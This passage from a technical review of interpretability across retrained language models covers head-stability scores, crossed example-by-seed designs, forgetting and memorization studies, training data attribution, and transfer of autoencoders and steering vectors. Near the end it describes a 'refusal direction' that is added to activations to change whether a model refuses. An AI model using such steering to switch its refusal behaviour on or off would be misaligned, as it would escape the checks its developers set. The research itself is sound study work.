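1. Take a head in the anchor and a head in the same layer of another refit. Run both models on one prompt, write each head's table as a single list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. Identical patterns score 1.
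2. Repeat this for 100 prompts and average the results.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the other refit and keep the highest average. If the averages are 0.35, 0.82 and 0.41, the head scores 0.82 against this refit.
4. Average these best scores over all the other refits.

In the configuration with eight layers, eight heads per layer and MLP blocks, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

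A head might score poorly because its counterpart formed in a neighbouring layer. To check this, the researchers also searched every layer of the other refit. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, although heads in the middle layers matched neighbouring layers more often. The wider search raised the scores only slightly, so counterparts in other layers explain little of the dip.

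Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, especially in the middle layers. Some of this fall may come from the measure itself, as we can see from two simple heads, one that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first.

| | Attention of the previous-token head | Attention of the first-token head |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
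| Token 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The first token has nothing before it, so every head has the same first row. Here the second row is the same too, because the previous token is also the first one. The cosine similarity is 2/3, or 0.67, even though the heads follow different rules. It would be 0.40 with five tokens and 0.04 with 50. A short prompt can therefore make unrelated heads look alike.

### Weight decay and the residual stream

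The two training methods were Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. It raised the scores of the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and of all the models without them, but barely changed how well the models predicted text. If two developers train models with the same design and data, the similarity of their heads could therefore depend on a setting that has almost no effect on performance.

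Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the correlation between query weights and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. The correlation is uninformative in the two-layer models because two points always lie on a line.

More evenly spread attention could also explain both findings. Smaller query weights tend to spread a head's attention more evenly, and two evenly spread patterns resemble each other whatever the heads do with the information. Weight decay may have made the heads' functions more alike, or it may only have spread their attention more evenly. Comparing deliberately mismatched heads under both training methods would help to show which.

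The researchers also measured how stable the residual stream is between refits. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar a model's activity is for each pair of prompts and then compares these similarities between refits. By this measure, the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads. Rotation does not affect CKA, so two refits can score highly even if they store the same information in different directions. CKA and the head score are also on different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 and a head score of 0.7 would not show that the residual stream is more stable.

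Models retrained from other seeds give similar outputs, which is some independent reason to expect agreement in the later stages of their computation. In GPT-2 small, backup heads can take over from the copying heads, so different sets of heads could plausibly produce similar activity in the residual stream.

### What a score of 0.70 leaves open

A layer's score is the average of its heads' scores, not the share of heads that recur. If a layer of eight heads scores 0.70, all eight might score 0.70, or four might score 1.0 and the rest 0.40, so readers can't tell from the layer score whether a particular head has a counterpart. Bali and colleagues report that some layers are uniform while others are mixed.

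An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it does with the information. Name-copying heads and heads that suppress repeated words can both attend to an earlier name, but the first kind raises the model's score for that name and the second lowers it. If their patterns were identical, a comparison of attention patterns would rate them a perfect match despite their opposite effects. Such a comparison can also miss a shared function. GPT-2 small has two kinds of heads that detect the repeated "John", and they attend to different words. If two models trained from different seeds each relied on a different kind, their patterns would differ even though both models detected the repetition.

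The head score also has no baseline like the one Gurnee and colleagues subtracted for neurons. This matters because, within a single network, heads in the early and late layers have similar patterns, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer look alike, almost any head in another refit is a good match. These differences in redundancy may partly explain why scores are high at both ends of the network and dip in the middle. A useful baseline would be each head's best match among the other heads in the same layer of its own network.

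Bali and colleagues also switched off one head at a time in the anchor and measured how much worse the model predicted the prompts. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones, so they conclude that the most important heads might be the hardest to find again in another refit.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy, and each is calculated from 8 to 16 heads. Redundancy could also produce the same trend. Switching off one of several similar heads may do little harm because the others can compensate, whereas a distinctive head has no backup, and distinctive heads also score poorly for stability. Switching off groups of similar heads would show whether the stable heads matter less or only have more backups.

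### When a head forms and where

Attention patterns are one of several things that two refits might share. Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms can correspond.

| Axis | What the two refits share |
|---|---|
| Function | Each has a head that does the job, wherever it is |
| Position | The head is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | The head forms after a similar amount of training |
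| Relations | The head works with the same kinds of other heads |
| Configuration | The head occupies a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and similarity on the other axes as further evidence. Induction heads are similar across models on several of these axes. When a token repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's score. Researchers have found these heads in models of many sizes, where they form at similar points in training and depend on other heads that attend to the previous token.

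Trott tested position and development on these previous-token heads, using nine refits each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. Each model read ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is its average attention from each token to the one before:

R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(3, 2) is the share of attention that the third token puts on the second. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the head scores 0.8.

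The highest-scoring head in each refit developed in almost the same way during training. Strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The score curves of two refits of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

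These correlations overstate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. The similar timing of the rise is better evidence. Each curve plots the highest score of any head at each checkpoint, so it could stay smooth even if a different head became the top scorer.

The position of previous-token heads varied more. In Pythia 14M, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some training runs and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, their positions had little in common beyond some tendency towards the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so whether they correspond in function, the one axis that Trott considers necessary, remains untested.

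### Heads that change roles during training

A difference between two models trained from different seeds may also depend on when their training stopped. Tigges and colleagues followed single training runs. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, but it lost this role towards the end of training as head 11.0 was taking it up.

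To test whether the algorithm also changed, the researchers worked out the name circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps, from detecting the repeated name to adjusting the two names' scores. At earlier checkpoints, they measured how much of the relevant effect came from the heads then filling each role. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

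The larger Pythia models used the same three steps, but they also had a kind of head for detecting repetition that the circuit in Pythia 160M lacks.

Refits may differ more than checkpoints from one run, which share their starting weights and early training. The results still suggest comparing the difference between refits with the difference between two late checkpoints of one run, as a control. If head 4.6 can lose its role without retraining, its absence from a refit is weak evidence that the refit learned the task in another way.

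### Comparisons between model families

Most researchers can't afford to retrain models with billions of weights, so they compare models that different developers have already trained. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights compute which of two numbers is larger. Models of different sizes in Alibaba's Qwen family used similar circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

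Models from different families can all compare numbers correctly while doing it in different ways. But the families can differ in their data, design and training methods as well as their training seeds. Models within the Qwen family have similar circuits, which suggests that some of the choices they share matter, but the comparison can't show which ones, or how much a Qwen model would change if Alibaba retrained it from another seed.

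Some mechanisms recur even in models with very different designs. *Towards Universality* reports that Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention, have induction circuits structurally analogous to those in transformers. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that increment items in ordered sequences, such as numbers and days, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion weights.

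Trott suggests that induction recurs more widely than some other mechanisms because it works directly on sequences of tokens and helps predict the next token, the task every language model trains on. A mechanism that researchers define through a human concept may be less likely to recur. Number comparison is arguably closer to this kind, although a few examples can't establish a general rule.

### Choosing the level of description

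Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many claims about circuits, such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects", are too specific to be scientific explanations. If different neurons can do this, the claim describes a detail of one network. A theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across networks.

They support this by citing Tigges and colleagues as finding that the neurons taking part in a mechanism fluctuate. But that study tracked attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that more than 95% of neurons have no close counterpart, at any index, in the same model trained from another seed.

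Some claims are still best made about individual neurons. For example, copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds tend to have a neuron for a particular letter. A neuron's role sometimes carries over from one copy to another, but its index never does, so such a claim can't specify which neuron it is.

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that even high-level mechanisms can vary widely between training runs and lead to different behaviour in unusual cases. The small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on group composition used the same general algorithm but different representations. A description loose enough to fit every retrained model may not explain anything.

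The best level of description is the most specific one that still holds when the model is retrained from new seeds, and researchers have to find it separately for each mechanism. In Pythia 14M, for example, some head attended strongly to the previous token across seeds, starting after about 2 billion training tokens, but that head was not always in layer 3.

The right level also depends on what the claim is for. Biderman and colleagues want a theory of how training produces mechanisms. They point out that comparing seeds to find such a theory treats the differences between refits as noise. They accept that explaining a single model's answer has practical uses, such as product assurance and compliance. Someone who wants to switch off a mechanism in a deployed model needs to know exactly where it is in that model, even if no refit has it in the same place.

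## Following single examples across retrained models

Comparing heads or neurons across retrained models shows whether similar parts recur, but not whether the models use those parts on the same inputs. Suppose one network's copying heads contribute a lot to the answer for sentence A and little for sentence B. If the difference reappears in most retrained models, it probably comes from the sentences, given the design and the training data. If it disappears or reverses, an explanation of why the first network treats A and B differently may apply only to that network, even though every retrained model has copying heads.

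### Measuring every example in every refit

To find out, a researcher has to measure the same examples in every refit, which statisticians call a crossed design. The results form a table with one row per example and one column per refit, and each entry is the sum of four parts:

Y(i, s) = μ + a(i) + b(s) + c(i, s)

Here μ is the overall mean. The example effect a(i) is the difference between example i's average over all refits and μ, and the seed effect b(s) is the difference between refit s's average over all examples and μ. The interaction c(i, s) is what remains. A small table of invented effect scores illustrates this.

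| | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Average | Example effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Sentence B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sentence C | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Seed effect | +1 | −1 | | |

For sentence C in refit 1, the mean, the example effect and the seed effect add up to 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The actual score is 3, so the interaction is +1. In refit 2, the interaction is −1. As a result, C scores above B in one network and far below it in the other.

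With many examples and refits, the researcher can estimate how much of the variance comes from each part. As an illustration, suppose that the example effect accounts for a share of 0.2, the seed effect for 0.1 and the interaction for 0.7. Call the list of all the examples' scores in one refit its profile. The seed effect moves every score in a profile by the same amount, so it doesn't change the correlation between two profiles, which is

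0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.22.

Averaging over ten refits divides the interaction's variance by ten. If the researcher averages the profiles of ten refits and compares the result with the average of ten others, the correlation is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.07) ≈ 0.74.

If the effects follow a normal distribution, these correlations also determine how often a difference keeps its direction. If A scores above B in one refit, it will do so in another about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between two averages of ten refits each, the direction matches about 77% of the time. A study could therefore report a fairly reproducible average profile even though one network's profile only weakly predicts another's.

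The interaction also includes measurement error, because an effect score depends on which altered sentence is used. Testing several altered versions of each example would show whether a refit treats A and B differently or whether the gap depends on one choice of wording. Differences in scale can also add to the interaction. If every score in refit 2 is twice the score in refit 1, the profiles correlate perfectly, but the additive formula counts part of the doubling as interaction, so it is worth reporting both the correlation and the variance shares.

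### Matching components by function first

A developer can run the same example through every retrained version of a model, but a component's number does not identify the same component in each version. A table of effect scores for head 9.9 in ten retrained models would compare a copying head with nine heads that only share its number. The interaction between sentence and model would look large even if all ten models handled every sentence alike.

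The researcher therefore first has to find the heads that fill the same role in each refit, using a separate set of prompts. If the researcher instead chose the heads whose profiles best match those in the first refit, the selection itself would inflate the reported agreement. Finding no head with the role in a refit is also a result, and dropping that refit would make the mechanism look more stable than it is.

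It also helps to patch all the heads that share a role together, because networks can divide that role among heads differently. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models with some of the training data removed or repeated. In Pythia 14M, no head's induction score changed by much more than 0.1. In Pythia 160M, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as if those heads had taken over its role. A table that tracked only the first head would show a large change in the mechanism, when much of the change might be in which head performs the role.

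### Images that a classifier forgets

Most of the evidence concerns behaviour. A right or wrong answer means the same thing in every network, so researchers can compare networks without matching their components. They can still mismatch the examples, as happened in a study of forgetting.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two existing image classifiers, ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and DeiT-Small (a transformer), by training them further on new data. They used retinal scans from the OCTDL collection and photographs of 200 bird species. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they recorded whether the network classified each training image correctly. A network forgets an image if it classifies it correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. For each image, they fitted a decay constant to measure how quickly the network forgot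 it.

Daga and Ramu found rank correlations in forgetting of 0.35 to 0.53 between runs when they matched images by file. An earlier version of the study matched images from the same runs by their row in the data, which gives correlations of 0.002 to 0.137, and concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. The seed in that version also decided which images went into the training set, so row 50 in one run was usually a different picture from row 50 in another. After rematching the images, Daga and Ramu trained ten more runs of each kind on one fixed training set.

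| Data and network | Matched by file, training set varies | Matched by file, training set fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Retinal scans, DeiT-Small | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Birds, DeiT-Small | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The mistake produced no error message and no implausible numbers. Daga and Ramu recommend checking that a run correlated with itself gives exactly 1. That check would probably have missed this mistake, since both copies of the run have their rows in the same order. Shuffling one copy's rows first would make the check more useful.

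If the formula for averages holds for these rank correlations, profiles averaged over ten runs would correlate at about 0.85 to 0.93. A single run only moderately predicts which images another run will forget.

The correlation depends mostly on whether a network ever forgets an image. Between 55% and 77% of images were never forgotten once learned, and fewer than 1% followed the steady decline that a decay constant assumes. When a network did forget an image, it usually learned it again soon after. Simpler measures correlate about as well between runs, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.56 for the number of times a network forgot an image and 0.41 to 0.72 for the epoch in which it first learned the image.

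Both classifiers started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so the seed changed only the new final layer, the random alterations to the images and the order of the data. Models retrained from entirely new starting weights would have less in common and might agree less.

The example effects that recur depend partly on the architecture. On the retinal scans, agreement between ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small was 0.30, lower than the agreement between retrained copies of either one. On the birds it was 0.19. DeiT-Small trained for fewer epochs, but the gap remained at equal numbers of epochs. An example effect is therefore a property of an example for a particular architecture and dataset, and different images may be hard for another architecture.

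### Lucky runs and hard images

Zhang, Ma and colleagues reported a much higher correlation between runs in an earlier study, *Unified Regularity Measures for Sample-wise Learning and Generalization* (2021). They trained the classifier ResNet-110 ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They counted how often the network classified each image correctly and how often it forgot the image, and used the two counts as coordinates on a map. The average correlation between runs was 0.86 for training images and 0.87 for test images.

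These figures compare how crowded the map is around each image, so they aren't comparable with the 0.35 to 0.59 for forgetting. An image could move to another, equally crowded part of the map without lowering the correlation. Most images are easy and lie in one dense corner, which also raises the correlation. The number of times an image went from right to wrong varied between runs, from zero to four for one test image.

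Jordan (2023) trained far more networks in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, with 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs at each of four training lengths. After 64 epochs, the runs averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test images, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second. A lucky seed thus gives a network that gets more of one particular set of images right but has almost no advantage on others.

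Each image has its own success rate. The retrained networks classified image 776 correctly in 36.2% of runs and image 796 in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, the networks would get both images right in 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of runs. The actual figure was 21.83%. If all the images were independent, each with its own success rate, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145%, very close to the 0.149% that Jordan measured.

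Different runs still fail on many of the same images, and Jordan's figures let us estimate how many. An image that a fraction ε of runs get wrong has a variance of ε(1 − ε) between runs. A standard deviation of 0.145% over 10,000 test images implies that this variance averages about 0.021. The total variance of a right-or-wrong score with 5.58% errors is 0.0558 × 0.9442, or about 0.053. So about 60% of the variance comes from the example effect and 40% from the interaction, with almost nothing left for the seed effect. Two runs would each get about 558 images wrong and have about 350 of those in common, compared with about 31 if their errors were unrelated.

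Seeds matter more when training is short, when fine-tuning is unstable or when the test images come from a different source. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned networks to judge whether two objects in an image are identical. A transformer fine-tuned on pairs of squiggles usually reached nearly 100% on three other kinds of object, but one of its five seeds did much worse. Two of five seeds also did much worse for a convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters. An average over five such seeds would describe neither the good runs nor the bad ones, so a crossed study should plot the refits separately before calculating variance shares.

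### Sequences that a language model memorizes

Language models can repeat some of their training text word for word. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers filtered sequences that a model had memorized out of the training data and trained again. The new model still completed some of them exactly. When the researchers repeated the training on the same filtered data, each model completed about as many sequences, but the overlap between runs was not very high. As they added runs, the sequences completed in every run settled into a core set.

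As in Jordan's results, the total is stable, but some of the examples that make it up change. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes memorization as largely deterministic, with the same easy examples recurring across model sizes and seeds. Its clearest figures compare model sizes. Pythia 1.4B, for example, memorized 96% of the examples that Pythia 1B did. For seeds, the paper counts an example as memorized if any of three runs memorized it, so its counts don't show which examples only one run memorized. Both papers find a core of examples that recurs. Chance may matter more for the filtered sequences because the retrained models never saw them in full.

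What a model has memorized also changes during a single training run. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), models forgot personal details but could reproduce them again at later checkpoints. The paper suggests that chance may influence which samples a model memorizes more than researchers had thought. Each retrained model therefore needs measurements at several late checkpoints, as with attention heads that change roles.

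### The influence of single training examples

Training data attribution estimates how much a particular training example changed a model's answer to a query. The direct test is to retrain the model without that example, but removing one example usually has a small effect, which the randomness of training can easily hide.

*f-INE* (2025) shows that a model's error on a given data point varies considerably between training runs, so influence scores calculated from that error vary too. The method treats influence as a statistical test, comparing the estimated distributions of a gradient-based score with and without the training example. The easier the two distributions are to tell apart, the greater the example's influence. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) notes that changing only the seed can give widely different results, and therefore averages over several models.

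*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes between noise from retraining the model and noise from the attribution method, which may itself use random samples. It also points out that all queries to one trained model share that model's training noise, so their errors are correlated. Running more queries on the same model therefore can't average this noise away.

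The experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) comes close to the full crossed design. The researchers chose 50 training examples at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. They deleted each example from its batch without shifting later batches, so the runs for one seed otherwise used the same data in the same order. For each query, this gives a table of 50 removed examples by 50 seeds. The paper averages over the seeds to reduce noise, which is sensible for testing an attribution method. The average can't show whether an example that mattered with one seed also mattered with another, but the separate results for each seed could.

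Groups of examples give slightly more stable results than single ones. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies tabular-data models trained on artificial tasks. Influence rankings had a stability score of 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for tasks grouped by the process that generated them. Averaging within a group would be expected to increase stability. The comparison varied both seeds and checkpoints, so it does not isolate the effect of the training seed.

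The seed in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) is a sampling seed. The five highest-ranked features in two samples of 2,000 prompts had two to four features in common (a Jaccard index of 0.25 to 0.67).

### Influence on an attention head

Chen and colleagues applied data attribution to the inside of the model. They asked which training examples helped an attention head to form, using the score

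I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

L(z) is the model's error on training example z, and f measures how well the head does its job. For an induction head, f is how much the head adds to the score of the right next token in repeated random sequences. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's own weights only, and H corrects for the curvature of the error. An example scores highly if training on it would change these weights in a way that strengthens the head.

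The scores were tested by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Removing the highest-scoring examples (generally about 10% of the data or less) while induction heads were forming delayed the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were repetitive, such as LaTeX or XML code. The heads eventually became about equally strong in all versions, so these examples mainly affected when the heads formed.

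Chen and colleagues report that the highest-ranked examples are highly consistent across random seeds. They show this only in a chart and don't say whether they retrained the model or changed the seed of some other step. In their main experiments, they kept Pythia's original seeds. Better evidence comes from text they generated from patterns in the influential examples. Text based on Pythia 14M's examples raised Pythia 160M's induction score by 9.8%, while text based on Pythia 160M's own examples raised it by 2.6%. So at least some of the useful patterns aren't specific to one trained network, but this doesn't show that single examples keep their rank.

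### The experiment that is missing

Other studies have parts of the design. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) breaks down the memorization of single sequences by weight and removes it by changing a small set of influential weights. This measures causal effects inside the model for individual examples, but the study compares Pythia models of different sizes. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments that swapped internal activity between models while they produced memorized text. More than half of the swaps that produced memorized tokens involved only parts used for general language modelling. Those experiments also compared different models without isolating the effect of the training seed.

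*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows attention heads through 154 checkpoints in each of nine separately trained versions of Pythia 14M, to see whether heads that help with ambiguous words form at similar times and places. Like the studies of head stability, it compares heads. For image classifiers, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares maps of the image regions that affect the answer. The maps for single images can vary between training seeds, but correlations over the whole dataset were stable.

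None of these studies causally measures an internal mechanism for each example in each retrained model. Agreement in behaviour can't replace such measurements, because two networks might get the same image wrong for different reasons. Behaviour also gives little information when a model is nearly always right. GPT-2 small prefers the correct name in 99.3% of the sentences about Mary and John, so a right-or-wrong score would hardly vary between sentences, even though the contribution of its copying heads might vary a lot.

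*PolyPythias* (2025) already provides the models for such a study, with ten training seeds at each of five model sizes. A researcher could take the ten versions of Pythia 160M, find the heads that copy names in each, and measure their joint effect on the same 500 sentences. That gives 5,000 scores for each choice of altered sentence and takes far less compute than training another model. Several refits of the small transformers with two known routes would provide a positive control, since switching off their attention heads should affect copied answers much more than memorized ones in every refit. Most of the uncertainty would come from having only ten refits, however many sentences the researcher used. Daga and Ramu faced the same limit with their ten runs, which form 45 pairs. When they resampled whole runs instead of treating the pairs as independent, their confidence intervals became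 2 to 2.5 times as wide.

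## Carrying features and directions from one model to another

Two refits can store the same information along different directions of the residual stream, just as their copying heads can have different index numbers. A tool that reads a fixed direction taken from the first network may find nothing in the second, even if both compute the same thing.

### A quarter turn

Suppose two networks each have a two-dimensional residual stream and use it to store n, the number of open brackets. Network A stores n as (n, 0), and network B stores it as (0, n). Rotating A's activity by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x), gives B's activity.

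A later component in A reads the number with the weights (2, 0), and its counterpart in B uses (0, 2). For three open brackets, A computes 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6 and B computes 0 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. Rotating a vector and the weights that read it by the same angle never changes the result. If every component in B reads and writes in the rotated coordinates, the two networks give identical outputs. (Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, and the symmetry is exact only after part of that rescaling has moved into the weights.)

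Suppose a sparse autoencoder with a single feature is trained on A. Its encoder reads the first coordinate, and its decoder writes the same number back to that coordinate.

| | Activity | Feature | Rebuilt activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| Network B | (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Network B, rotated back | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |

A tool built on network A can have an explained variance far below zero on network B, even if B stores exactly the information the tool was built to find. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the tool's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. Suppose B's activity is (0, 3) on one input and (0, 5) on another. Guessing the average, (0, 4), gives a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. The tool from A outputs (0, 0) both times,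 for an error of 9 + 25 = 34, so its explained variance is 1 − 34/2 = −16.

### Rotations between refits

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, independent researcher McCann (2026) claims that real refits differ in this way. The experiments used refits of a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets (about 104,000 weights) and nine refits of Pythia 70M (71 million weights).

When McCann applied a sparse autoencoder from one Pythia refit to the others, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the place in the network. It was negative throughout the later layers. McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of refits:

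1. Run both networks on the same batch of text and subtract each network's average activity.
2. Find the rotation R that brings the second network's activity A₂ closest to the first's, A₁, by minimizing the total squared difference ‖A₂R − A₁‖².
3. Rotate the second network's activity by R and apply the first network's autoencoder to it.

This raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia without any retraining. In the bracket network, the explained variance came within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on the network it was trained on. A rotation would also be consistent with the high agreement that Bali and colleagues found between refits' residual streams, since their measure ignores rotation.

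The fitted rotations are large and look random. For a rotation matrix R in d dimensions, the distance from the identity matrix is √(2d − 2t), where t is the sum of R's diagonal entries. A random rotation has t close to 0, which gives a distance of about √1,024 = 32 for Pythia's 512 dimensions. The measured average was 31.99. The angles through which the fitted rotations turn different planes were also distributed as they would be for a rotation drawn uniformly at random.

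In a post about the same work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinize this claim in particular. A rotation can pass both tests without being random. For example, moving every coordinate one place along, and the last to the front, also gives a distance of 32 and evenly spread angles. McCann checked separately that the rotations are not close to any such reordering, but other regular rotations could still pass. Directions in which the activity hardly varies also have little influence on the fit, so part of R may look random because the data barely constrain it.

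### How dictionaries can match and still fail

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each refit and compared their decoder vectors without rotating them. At the intermediate layers of both kinds of network, at least about 98% of features had a counterpart in another autoencoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In Pythia, the average similarity of the best matches was 0.91 to 0.93. Yet the autoencoders failed when applied to each other's networks.

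Both results can hold because they test different things. The match compares the decoder vectors of two autoencoders, each trained on its own network. Reconstruction tests one autoencoder on a new network, so the result also depends on whether its encoder picks out the right features there. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree but the encoder reads from a rotated frame.

In two dimensions, decoder vectors can easily match even though their features have different functions. If A's dictionary has features pointing up, down, left and right, and B's is the same dictionary after a quarter turn, every decoder vector in A has a match in B that points the same way. But the feature that points up in B has the same function as the one that points right in A.

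It is hard to see how rotation alone could produce this in 512 dimensions, because a random rotation would turn the decoder vectors too. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, the best match for an unrelated direction has a similarity of only about 0.16. Something other than the networks' activity may have made the vectors alike. For example, if all the autoencoders began from the same tool seed and their decoders moved little during training, the vectors would match regardless of what the networks had learned. McCann doesn't say whether they shared a seed. The figure also looks high beside the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for two autoencoders on one Pythia model, although their test was stricter. Repeating the comparison with a different tool seed for each refit would show whether a shared seed explains the match.

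The failed reconstruction and its repair don't depend on the 98% figure, but the repair is less informative than it seems. In the bracket network, random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activity scored 0.94 to 0.98, while the rotated refits scored 0.976 to 0.990. So an autoencoder can reconstruct almost anything with the right average and covariance, whether or not its features still mean the same thing.

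A better test is whether a feature activates on the same tokens in both refits. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore recovers a good deal of real correspondence, but many features still behave differently.

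McCann also tried steering, adding a direction to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Without rotation, directions from one Pythia refit changed the predictions of other refits 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the predictions of the refit they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure shows only how much the predictions change, not which way. According to the abstract, the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the post lists better steering after rotation among the predictions still to be tested.

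### Linear maps between different models

Models of different sizes have residual streams of different widths, so no rotation can map one onto the other. Researchers instead use a linear map, which predicts each coordinate of one model's activity as a weighted sum of the other's coordinates, plus a constant. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used such maps to transfer sparse autoencoders between models. Starting from a smaller model's autoencoder could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

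Steering vectors for languages transferred better between models when the language was more common in web text. In one test involving Bulgarian and English, Gemma 2 2B's own vector succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 1% for the vector carried over from Gemma 2 9B.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, looked for the cause of such differences. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, and fitted maps for all 110 ordered pairs. Each map came from running both models on the same unlabelled prompts. The researchers then carried over three tools:

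- The refusal direction is the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests.
- The correctness direction is the average activity on correct answers minus that on incorrect ones. It picks answers to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC and TruthfulQA.
- The sentiment probe uses the difference between positive and negative film reviews to classify new ones.

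For refusal and correctness, they measured how much of the effect of the target model's own tool the carried tool reproduced:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of own tool − effect of no tool)

Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 82% with its own direction, and 42% with a direction carried over from another model. Recovery is then (42 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 50%. For correctness, the "no tool" score comes from choosing the answer the model considers most probable.

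| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, carried over | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
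| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The general set had 5,400 questions from nine domains. The relevant prompts, all unlabeled, were harmful and harmless requests for the refusal direction, candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. With these relevant prompts, tools carried from another model were nearly as good as the target models' own. The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. Recovery can exceed 100% because a model's own direction is also an estimate and may not be the best one.

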